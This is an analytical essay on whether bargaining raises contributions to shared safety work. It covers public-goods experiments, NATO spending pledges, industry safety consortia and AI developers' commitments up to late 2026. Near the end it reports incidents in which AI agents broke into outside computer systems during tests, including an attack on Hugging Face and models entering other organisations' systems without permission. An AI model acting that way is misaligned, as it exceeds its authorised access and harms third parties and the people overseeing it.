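Announcements helped unequal groups the most. These groups tended to succeed when the richer players showed early that they would contribute more than the poorer ones. That fits Olson's view that the largest member carries most of the burden, but announcements also affected whether groups reached their target. With only ten groups in each experimental condition, the exact success rates are uncertain.

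Talk can do this because a known target changes the incentives. *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) shows how. Ten players each have ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip pays €0.05 to each player. If the group contributes fewer than 150 chips, everyone loses €15. The players can propose a target and make pledges before they contribute, but neither the proposals nor the pledges are binding.

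If every player contributes 15 chips, the group just reaches the target. A player who holds back one chip saves €1 but loses more than €15, so nobody gains by cheating. The players only have to agree on the plan and believe that the others will follow it. Most groups did this and avoided the loss.

In another treatment, the players knew only that the target lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it, plus the usual €0.05. A chip that costs €1 returns only about €0.20 to that player, so a self-interested player keeps it, although it is worth €2 to the group. Without the €1 chips, the group can reach only 100, where disaster is still almost certain. A player who then keeps all ten cheap chips saves €1 and gives up only about €0.65. Self-interested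 players therefore contribute nothing, and disaster is certain. The groups still talked and made pledges, but they almost always failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, did little harm when the target was known.

Nobody knows how much safety research would prevent an AI disaster, so a general promise to do enough resembles the treatment with the uncertain target. Funding a joint testing laboratory with a fixed price is closer to the treatment with the known target. Developers may therefore find it easier to reach a specific funding target than to agree on an acceptable level of risk, even if the risk is what they care about.

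### Students and companies

These experiments isolate causes well because two groups can face identical payoffs and differ only in whether they may talk, which never happens among real companies. The results show that promises can affect what people do even when nobody can enforce them. They also show that a deal can fail because people find it unfair, even when everyone involved would gain from it.

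These results may not apply to firms. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) notes that critics thought much early research on the prisoner's dilemma had little relevance outside the laboratory. Researchers have since run some of the games in the field. In *Taking experiments to the field in indigenous communities* (2013), groups of five in eight Indian communities with long traditions of mutual trust played a common-pool game with and without discussion. Such work tests whether the findings depend on using students as subjects, but villagers who share a forest are not much more like corporate boards than students are.

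One obvious difference between these experiments and bargaining among AI developers is the amount of money involved. Players in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment earned an average of €23.90 for about two hours. Someone might reject an unfair deal to make a point when doing so costs a few euros, but accept it when rejecting it would cost a large part of a company's research budget. The common-pool results also suggest that temptation matters, since talk achieved less when players had 25 tokens than when they had 10. AI developers have far more to gain by breaking a promise, though they also expect to deal with each other for longer than the players did.

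In a company, the person who makes a promise is also not the person who pays for it. If talk works because people feel bound by their own word, a chief executive's promise may do little to bind the board, investors or a successor. Laboratory players also usually learn after every round exactly how much the group contributed, whereas a developer can hide cuts to its safety research for much longer, which makes scolding and fines harder to use.

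Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), groups of AI agents shared a resource such as a fishery. Most models used it up, and the groups that preserved it relied critically on communication. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) had models play a public goods game with optional sanctions, and found that several models trained to reason at length contributed less than ordinary models. Neither experiment gave the agents a company to run, with products to sell and a budget to divide between private and shared research. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would negotiate and an even poorer guide to how their developers would negotiate.

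## Field studies: military alliances and industries that shared safety costs

Countries in a military alliance bargain over a collective good with far more at stake than the few euros per player in an experiment. Forces that deter a common enemy protect every ally, but each government pays for its own. NATO's members have argued about how to share the cost since 1949, and their defence budgets are public. Economists can therefore check whether bargaining has changed what the allies spend from what each would have chosen separately.

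### Do NATO's members spend as if they decided alone?

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the share of national product they spent on defence. If allies decide independently, those with larger economies should spend a larger share. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The biggest exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, partly to suppress an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73.

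For common infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, the allies instead negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay. The pattern reversed, and countries with larger national incomes tended to spend a smaller share of them on infrastructure (a correlation of −0.54). Relative to its income, Norway paid seven times as much as the United States.

Olson and Zeckhauser attribute the reversal mainly to this sharing of the cost of each extra pipeline or depot. They also note that the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, so many small members were partly paying for something of their own. The comparison is good evidence that negotiation can change who pays, but it doesn't show how much infrastructure the allies would have built without an agreement.

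Fixed shares also work less well if members can ignore them. The United Nations assesses each member's contribution by a formula, and in 1961 members with larger economies tended to pay their assessments more fully (a correlation of 0.40 across 97 members).

Olson and Zeckhauser gave two reasons why allies bargain less over their main forces than firms bargain in a market. First, a large country that signs a treaty gives up its best threat, which is to leave a small ally undefended. Second, the United States could hardly cut its defence spending to nothing to put pressure on its allies, because the Soviet Union might have attacked before they gave in. A leading AI developer that stopped its safety work to put pressure on the others would run a similar risk.

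The correlation between size and spending does not prove that the allies decided independently. A negotiated deal can also leave the largest member with most of the cost, as the equal split among developers A, B and C did. In *A Method for Identifying the Public Good Allocation Process Within a Group*, McGuire and Groth (1985) therefore looked for differences in how members respond to each other.

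When one member values shared work more, the others contribute more under proportional cost sharing but not when each member decides independently. Suppose developer A in the three-developer example comes to value shared safety work 20% more. With no deal, A increases its work from 25 units to 36, and B and C still contribute nothing. If the three share costs in proportion to their benefits, the total rises from 100 units to 121, with B's contribution rising from 30 to 33 and C's from 20 to 22.

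The test on budget data compares two equations for the total defence an ally wants. An ally that decides alone benefits from its allies' forces without paying for them, so an extra billion dollars of allied defence has the same effect on the total it wants as an extra billion of its own income. An ally in a proportional cost-sharing deal responds instead to its own income and to the percentage of the cost it pays (its Lindahl share).

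Sandler and Murdoch (1990), in *Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior*, estimated two kinds of equation for ten NATO allies from 1956 to 1987, one assuming independent decisions and the other proportional cost sharing. Neither is a special case of the other, so they used tests designed to compare such models. The tests supported independent decisions for five of the ten allies and proportional cost sharing for none.

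This is the closest statistical test of Olson's claim, and it mostly favours him. The allies did not reach the efficient arrangement despite three decades of summits and planning meetings. But proportional cost sharing is a demanding standard. Under the equal split, A pays two-thirds of the cost of 100 units, although at that price it would choose only about 56. The cost-sharing equation would therefore fit badly, even though the deal had quadrupled the amount of work. The stronger evidence for Olson is that the independent model fitted half the allies, though it leaves the other half unexplained.

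### Whether the spending pledges worked

In September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO's leaders met in Wales and agreed to "aim to move towards" spending 2% of GDP on defence within a decade. They also agreed to spend a fifth of their defence budgets on equipment. Doug Lute, then the American ambassador to NATO, recalls in FPRI's *In conversation with Amb Doug Lute and Col Jordan Becker* (2024) that heads of government had never made such a spending pledge. The pledge carried no penalty, so in the theory's terms it was cheap talk, although a government that missed the target could expect public criticism from its allies.

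*NATO Members Spending Commitments and their Defense Burden* (Holcner, 2026) tracks defense spending by today's members except Iceland, which has no military. It uses data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and its average weights every country equally.

| | 2010 | 2014 | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of national product | 1.60% | 1.40% | 1.41% | 1.67% | 1.72% | 2.35% |
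| Median share | 1.49% | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.54% | 1.59% | 2.08% |

Spending fell before the pledge and rose after it, but the timing proves little because the pledge and the annexation came in the same year. Two details suggest that the threat mattered more. The allies had already endorsed the 2% figure in 2002 and 2006, without a deadline, and 27 of the 31 countries still cut their share between 2010 and 2014. And the average rose more than five times as fast per year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as it had from 2014 to 2021, although the pledge was the same in both periods. (The approaching deadline may explain part of the acceleration.)

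To separate the effect of the pledge from that of the threat from Russia, Becker (2024), in *Pledge and Forget*, compared two NATO members, Denmark and Norway, with Finland and Sweden, which faced the same threat but were outside NATO at the time and had made no pledge. Becker concluded that the pledge had raised spending, particularly on new equipment. The comparison involves only four countries, and Becker worked at the American mission to NATO when the allies agreed the pledge. But the comparison may understate the effect, because Finland and Sweden had no treaty guarantee of protection and so had more reason than Denmark and Norway to respond to Russia by arming themselves.

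Jens Krüger and Michael Neugart compared countries that had made the same pledge but faced different threats. For allies with a land border with Russia or Ukraine, they built a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of less exposed allies whose economies and military spending had followed a similar path before 2014. TU Darmstadt's *Turning point by increasing defense expenditures* reports that by 2022 the exposed allies were spending about one percentage point of GDP more than their twins, a large gap given their 2% target. This method cannot detect any effect of the pledge that was common to both groups.

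Krüger and Neugart also compared the less exposed allies with rich countries outside NATO, and found that these allies had not cut their spending while the front-line states increased theirs. This is mildly encouraging, because a country free riding on the front-line states' increases would probably have cut its own spending.

The threat also influenced who kept the promise. In *Setting targets*, Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck (2025) interviewed participants, compiled data on each ally, and found that a country's vulnerability and the cost of the target affected both when it agreed to the pledge relative to other allies and how far it complied. So governments mostly promised what suited them, as Olson would have expected. The small allies also still relied on the large ones. In *NATO at 70*, Kim and Sandler (2020) again found that larger economies spent larger shares in 2011–2017, a period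 that includes the first years of the pledge.

The number of NATO allies that reached 2% of GDP depends on how military spending is defined. SIPRI's figures put 11 above 2% in 2024, while the Heritage Foundation's *NATO's Underspending Problem*, which uses a different definition, counts 23 of 32 a decade after the 2014 Wales summit. If the definition of defence spending can be disputed this much, AI companies could disagree much more about what counts as spending on safety research.

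At their June 2025 summit in The Hague, the allies raised the target to 3.5% for core defence and another 1.5% for related needs such as cybersecurity, to be reached by 2035. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), core spending by the European allies and Canada rose by nearly 20% in 2025. Governments had set most of their 2025 budgets before the summit, so the new pledge can explain only a little of that rise. News.at's *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026) lists Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland as the five countries likely to reach the full target in 2026. All except Greece border Russia.

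Pressure from allies seems to get some lagging members to spend more. Nieuws.nl's *NAVO-uitgaven 2026* (2026) reports that Czechia and Albania, under heavy pressure before the 2026 summit in Ankara, were expected to just exceed the old 2% target, while Slovenia was still expected to miss it. The pledges have probably raised contributions somewhat, but less than fear of Russia has.

### Four industries that paid for safety together

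Companies are closer to AI developers than countries are, and several industries have negotiated joint safety work after a disaster.

**Nuclear power.** In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' belief that another accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Every utility with a working reactor joined. Members pay annual dues based on how many sites and reactors they run, and by 2010 INPO's budget was about $100 million a year.

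INPO grades each plant and lets the chief executives see each other's grades, but it has no legal power to close a plant. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. The federal regulator can shut a reactor down, and in 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it wrote the owner's board such a harsh letter that the company's top executives soon left. Rees treats the case as evidence that peer pressure worked much better when backed by a regulator.

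Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules in these years and every utility joined INPO, leaving no American non-members for comparison.

**Offshore oil.** The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days because nobody had equipment ready to cap it at that depth. In July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell agreed to contribute equally to an initial $1 billion fund for a shared containment system. They created the Marine Well Containment Company to run it, and BP and others joined later.

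Few companies had reason to cheat on this deal. The government had suspended deepwater drilling after the spill, and from November 2010 any company that wanted a permit had to show it had access to containment equipment. It could get access by joining, by paying a fee for each well, or by using a competing system that smaller operators had organised. The equipment was therefore a club good, and companies that didn't join had to pay for access some other way.

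The first version was ready in February 2011, and in a 2012 exercise Shell lowered the capping equipment to a depth of nearly 7,000 feet. This shows that the companies built what they had promised, but not that blowouts became rarer. The deal may mainly have saved money. With the permit rule in force, each of the four companies might otherwise have built its own system, at up to four times the total cost, even though two of them were unlikely to need one at the same time.

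**Clothing.** The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that eventually covered about 200 brands and 1,600 factories. Several brands often buy from the same factory, so a brand that pays for inspections by itself also protects its competitors' supply.

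Under the Accord, brands paid an annual fee of up to $500,000 that rose with the amount they bought. Factory owners were responsible for the cost of repairs, but the brands had to make sure the owners could afford them. Brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, and unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. Unions did so twice in 2016, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

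By 2018 the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though most factories were well behind schedule. The inspection fee, which was capped, caused much less trouble than the repairs, whose cost was open-ended. This fits the experiment in which groups nearly always reached a known target and nearly always missed an uncertain one.

Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) provides better evidence that enforcement itself matters. It reports a randomised experiment in 84 factories, conducted with a group of North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, that had declined to sign the Accord and ran a rival scheme. In some of the factories, the retailers enforced a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Those factories complied better and did somewhat better on measures of safety, with no sign of lower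 wages or employment. However, the experiment tested only one rule, and the factories already had to deal with the retailers' other safety demands.

**Software.** Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014, let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of web servers. It was in OpenSSL, free encryption software that much of the internet relied on. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Some of the richest companies in the world used the software and almost none of them paid for it, which makes this an unusually clear example of what happens when companies have no deal to share costs.

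Less than three weeks later, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Its founding members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, all of which later developed AI models. Each member promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, and the pledges totaled $3.9 million. Companies faced no penalty for staying out, and no regulator had demanded the fund. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, among other projects.

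In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, James Walden (2020) compared OpenSSL's development before and after Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, the number of code changes per month had tripled, the code was simpler, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden warns against using the number of vulnerabilities to measure security, since a project that finds few may not be looking for them. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of funding from those of the sudden attention.

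This case is the hardest of the four to reconcile with Olson's claim. The companies had acted independently for years and contributed almost nothing, and then a quick, unenforced agreement raised the total many times over. But $100,000 was trivial for them, and the fund covered only a small part of the free software they used. In December 2021, an equally serious flaw turned up in Log4j, a logging tool that volunteers maintained.

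### Agreements that did little, or made things worse

A disaster and a joint programme are not enough to make companies contribute to shared safety work. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt. Each company paid for its own improvements. In the early years the association did not punish companies that fell short or have outsiders check compliance.

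King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government to compare members of the programme with chemical companies that had not joined. After adjusting for each factory's size and line of business, they found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies with higher emissions had also been more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's good name. Looking only at members' own progress would have given the opposite impression of the programme, and the evidence on INPO lacks a comparison with non-members.

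Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. But in a separate study of 1996 to 2010, they found that members' plants had far fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an accident costs the plant's owner more than gradual pollution does. Another is that the association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the 2000s.

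Talks among carmakers allegedly had a worse result, an agreement to do less. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay smog-reducing equipment. The companies shared their pollution-control patents free of charge and, according to the government, agreed that none would announce or install a device before the others. They settled that October without admitting guilt, and the settlement prohibited such agreements.

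Free sharing gave each company less reason to invent a better device, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, even though the arrangement looked like cooperation on a collective good.

California's law gave the companies another reason to wait. It required exhaust devices on new cars only after the state had approved at least two, so the companies didn't have to install any until working devices existed. The carmakers told the state that they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then found that they could equip their 1966 models. That one-year difference is the closest thing to a measurement of how much the alleged agreement delayed the devices.

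The German case is better documented because the companies admitted their part. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The European Commission found that they had coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and had assured each other that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, but did not fine Daimler because it had reported the cartel.

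The Commission said it had no concerns about the companies' work on a standard filler neck for the tanks and a shared software platform for dosing the fluid. So the same engineers used the same series of meetings to develop things every company could use and to work on a promise to hold back.

*Colluding Against Environmental Regulation*, by Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, estimates the cartel's effects on the European car market. The three companies gained partly because each was less likely to stand out and be penalized when all of them polluted more. Car buyers also gained, because smaller tanks left more room and needed less fluid. The estimated harm from the extra pollution was larger than both gains.

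### What the successful deals had in common

The table compares all seven cases on the features that might explain the difference.

| | Disaster just before | Outside pressure to do more | Penalty for falling short | Cost to each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear institute | Yes | Regulator and insurer | Higher premiums, executives' jobs | Annual dues |
| Oil containment | Yes | Regulator | No drilling permit without access | Equal shares of an initial $1 billion |
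| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Unions and the public | Arbitration, lost orders | Capped fee, plus open-ended repairs |
| OpenSSL fund | Yes | Publicity only | None | $100,000 a year |
| Responsible Care, early years | Yes, but four years earlier | Threat of new laws | None in practice | Open-ended |
| American smog devices | No | Regulator, with a rule that rewarded delay | None for delay | Own research |
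| German diesel cars | No | Regulator, but only up to a legal minimum | None for doing only the minimum | Own equipment |

All four successes came soon after a disaster. A disaster makes all the companies value shared safety more, and it makes rivals willing to negotiate while the public is watching. Under Olson's theory, companies that value safety more will do more of it even without negotiating. NATO after 2022 is a similar case. Some of the extra work in the four industries would therefore probably have happened without bargaining, except where a single company could do little alone, as with inspections of other utilities' reactors.

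Penalties matter most where a company can do less than it promised without being noticed. The chemical companies could adopt a code on paper and change little in the factory. The OpenSSL fund needed no penalties because a missed $100,000 payment is easy to notice, and saving that money is hardly worth the embarrassment. The three expensive deals all had some form of enforcement, and each relied on a party that was not a competitor: an insurer, a regulator, or a union that could go to arbitration.

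This help from outside also makes the successes weaker evidence that bargaining increases contributions. Once oil companies could not drill without containment equipment, each had an individual reason to pay for it, which it had lacked before the spill. This is an example of what Olson called "selective incentives", rewards only for those who contribute or punishments only for those who do not, which he expected large groups to need. The companies' negotiations helped them meet the requirement cheaply, but the requirement itself probably did more to get the equipment built.

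The carmakers also show that having a regulator is not enough. California's rule required devices only once they existed, and European law set a minimum that the German companies could all agree not to exceed. In both cases the companies gained by making more ambitious technology seem unavailable or unnecessary. Under the oil rule, by contrast, companies gained by showing they had the equipment, because that allowed them to drill. A requirement that AI developers follow "the best available safety methods" could lead them to act like the carmakers if they decide among themselves what is available.

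Seven well-known cases cannot show how often such deals succeed, because failed talks leave few records. Successful institutions publish annual reports and attract historians, and illegal agreements leave court files, but companies that fail to agree on a joint safety fund seldom announce it. Many of those failures may also have involved a disaster, a penalty or a fixed bill. The NATO studies avoid this problem because every ally has a defence budget whether or not the talks achieved anything. Their results are less favourable to bargaining than the industry success stories.

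## The record among AI developers since 2023

AI developers have been making joint promises about safety since the summer of 2023. As with NATO and the oil companies, the test of each promise is whether a developer contributed more to shared safety work after the agreement than it would have alone. Nobody can observe what it would have done alone, so the best available evidence is what the same company did without an agreement and what companies outside the agreement did.

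The evidence on AI developers is thinner than the evidence on NATO, because developers do not routinely publish what they spend on safety research. Much of the record consists of announcements, and some comes from unnamed sources.

### Money for outside researchers

In July 2023, seven companies made promises to the White House, including to test their models before release and share information about risks. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Amazon and Meta joined later, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists all six as members.

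That October the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund for independent research, with a little over $10 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropists. Even if the companies had paid for all of it, they would have averaged about $2.5 million each. That January, Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about a thousand times the size of the fund. The fund has since paid for outside work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agent testing.

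The companies might have given this money anyway. In December 2023, OpenAI, one of the Forum's members, offered $10 million in grants under its own name for outside alignment research, about as much as the whole group had offered. Part of that money came from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had also given to the Forum's fund. The OpenSSL fund made a much clearer difference, because companies had given that project almost nothing before they agreed to share the cost.

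A company's promises are also an unreliable guide to what it does alone. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team had never received close to that amount.

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. It started with £15 million, and its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, OpenAI gave £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) and Microsoft joined, bringing the total to £27 million. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors by that September. Its gift to the Alignment Project was about 0.025% of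 that sum.

Here a government acted as the trusted broker Olson had in mind by setting up the fund, choosing the research priorities and asking the companies to contribute. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not publicly make their gifts conditional on each other's, so the project looks more like separate donations than a bargain. OpenAI's gift may have added to the total funding for shared safety work, or it may have replaced grants the company would otherwise have made itself.

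### A pledge with a deadline

The best evidence that a pledge changed what developers did comes from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to define the level of risk from their models that would be intolerable, and to publish policies for staying below it. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such policies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first eleven days of February 2025, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Some other signatories missed the deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft.

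The pledge, though, produced a set of documents. A published policy is useful to other developers, who can copy its thresholds and tests, but it mainly covers how a company treats its own models. It also costs little to write, and most of the expense comes when the company has to follow it.

Companies have been better at keeping promises that demand less of them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the promises that began with the 2023 White House meeting. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. They also don't measure how much of the work a company would have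 done without promising it.

### Warnings and cross-tests

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The shared information is a club good because only members receive it. Felstead notes that very few details about how the sharing works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agreement has prevented serious harm or led to very little sharing.

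In a trial in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published the results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's model Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse.

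This trial meets the test better than the money does. Either company could have bought ordinary access to the other's models, but switching off the safeguards required the other's consent, so this work would not have happened without a deal. The trial also fits Olson's later view that two firms of similar size can bargain successfully, since each had something the other wanted and neither could do much better by waiting.

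But the trial required little of either company, because both had already built the tests and only had to run them on another model. Felstead lists ways to cooperate that would require more, such as pooling computing power for safety work or jointly building models for use in tests.

The two companies were also competing for customers at the time. A few weeks before they published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. This fits Olson's point that the same firms can form an inclusive group for one purpose and an exclusive group for another.

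### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have also published clauses saying that their safeguards may depend on what their competitors do. These clauses mostly concern restraint in the market, because strict safeguards can delay a release or make a product less useful.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what protection a model needs before release. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had similar conditions in their policies.

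Such a clause could work as a threat. In the earlier example of three firms that agree to delay their releases, a firm that breaks the pact gains only until the others stop delaying too. If the others have announced that they will stop, the firm can expect its gain to be brief. The threat is also believable, because each of the others does better once it stops delaying.

As written, however, the clause is a weak threat. It states that OpenAI "may" adjust, without specifying which safeguards count as comparable or how far OpenAI would lower its own. It also names no rival, so a single careless developer could release OpenAI from its promise even if all the others had kept theirs. The clause works better as a way for OpenAI to drop a burdensome promise without appearing to break it.

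Anthropic dropped a stronger promise in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards Anthropic had ready, largely regardless of what other developers did. A firm that delays alone loses customers to its rivals, so we should expect such a promise to become harder to keep as competition increases. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

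According to *TIME*, the new policy promised to delay development if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition makes commercial sense, because a company that is ahead can slow down for a while without losing its place. But the promise does not apply when Anthropic is behind, however dangerous the models are.

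The new policy also promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts. This comes closest to the matching offers that Guttman studied, since a rival that does more can expect Anthropic to do more too. But a matching offer has to be measurable, and a rival can hardly check whether Anthropic's "efforts" have kept up with its own. It could easily check an offer to add $1 million to a shared testing laboratory for every $1 million it gave.

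OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, contains the most generous conditional promise. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AI with general human-level abilities before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." In Olson's terms, this is an offer to leave the market, which every firm would like its rivals to do. By September 2026, Anthropic was beating OpenAI "at its own game" (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), and OpenAI was still competing. Continuing to compete did not break the promise, which does not depend on commercial success. But OpenAI decides when the condition has been met, so no rival could count on the offer.

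### The talks of 2026

The developers' discussions became much more serious in the summer of 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's policy research arm, raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. A series of incidents followed in which AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests. In the worst one, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

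The table shows the main proposals and agreements that followed.

| | State in early December 2026 | Aim | What binds the developers to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's testing organisation | Proposed in July | Inclusive | Nothing yet |
| Evaluators working inside each company | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI | Inclusive | Nothing, since each company decides alone |
| Amodei's limits on the pace of progress | Proposed in September | Exclusive, with a shared safety benefit | Nothing yet |
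| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Inclusive, though its rules could keep rivals out | Undecided |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September | Inclusive | A voluntary promise |

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called in July for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He wrote that its funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Such an organisation would be shared safety work on a far larger scale than the Forum's fund. It would also have high fixed costs, like the joint laboratory that none of the three developers in the earlier example would build alone.

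On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The plan is divided into steps according to who would have to act. Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whether or not anyone followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

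This division closely follows the difference between inclusive and exclusive aims. Anthropic gives up some privacy and staff time by letting evaluators in, but it loses few customers if its rivals refuse to do the same. If it slowed down alone, it could lose its lead. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown, by contrast, would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He added that some kinds of coordination would need government help for legal reasons, and he asked for a narrow waiver from competition law.

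Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly welcomed the essay, as did Musk and Hassabis. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and five days later the company stopped releasing a new model over safety doubts. In a television interview the next day, he said that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

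OpenAI might have halted the model even if Amodei had written nothing, because it had its own reasons to be careful after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The halt therefore does not prove that talk alone can slow a race, though it sometimes can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. One halted rollout also does not show whether the company as a whole slowed down. Basu notes that on the day of Altman's interview, OpenAI presented a large set of products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

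### What developers did without a deal

Some of the most useful shared safety work of 2026 needed no agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Other developers can use such reports to fix their own test environments. Some of these incidents would probably have become public anyway, since they had outside victims, but the companies chose to publish details before anyone had agreed on a common reporting system.

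Anthropic also kept its promise about evaluators by giving METR's staff employee-like access in October. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four outside organisations, including METR.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this process the "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

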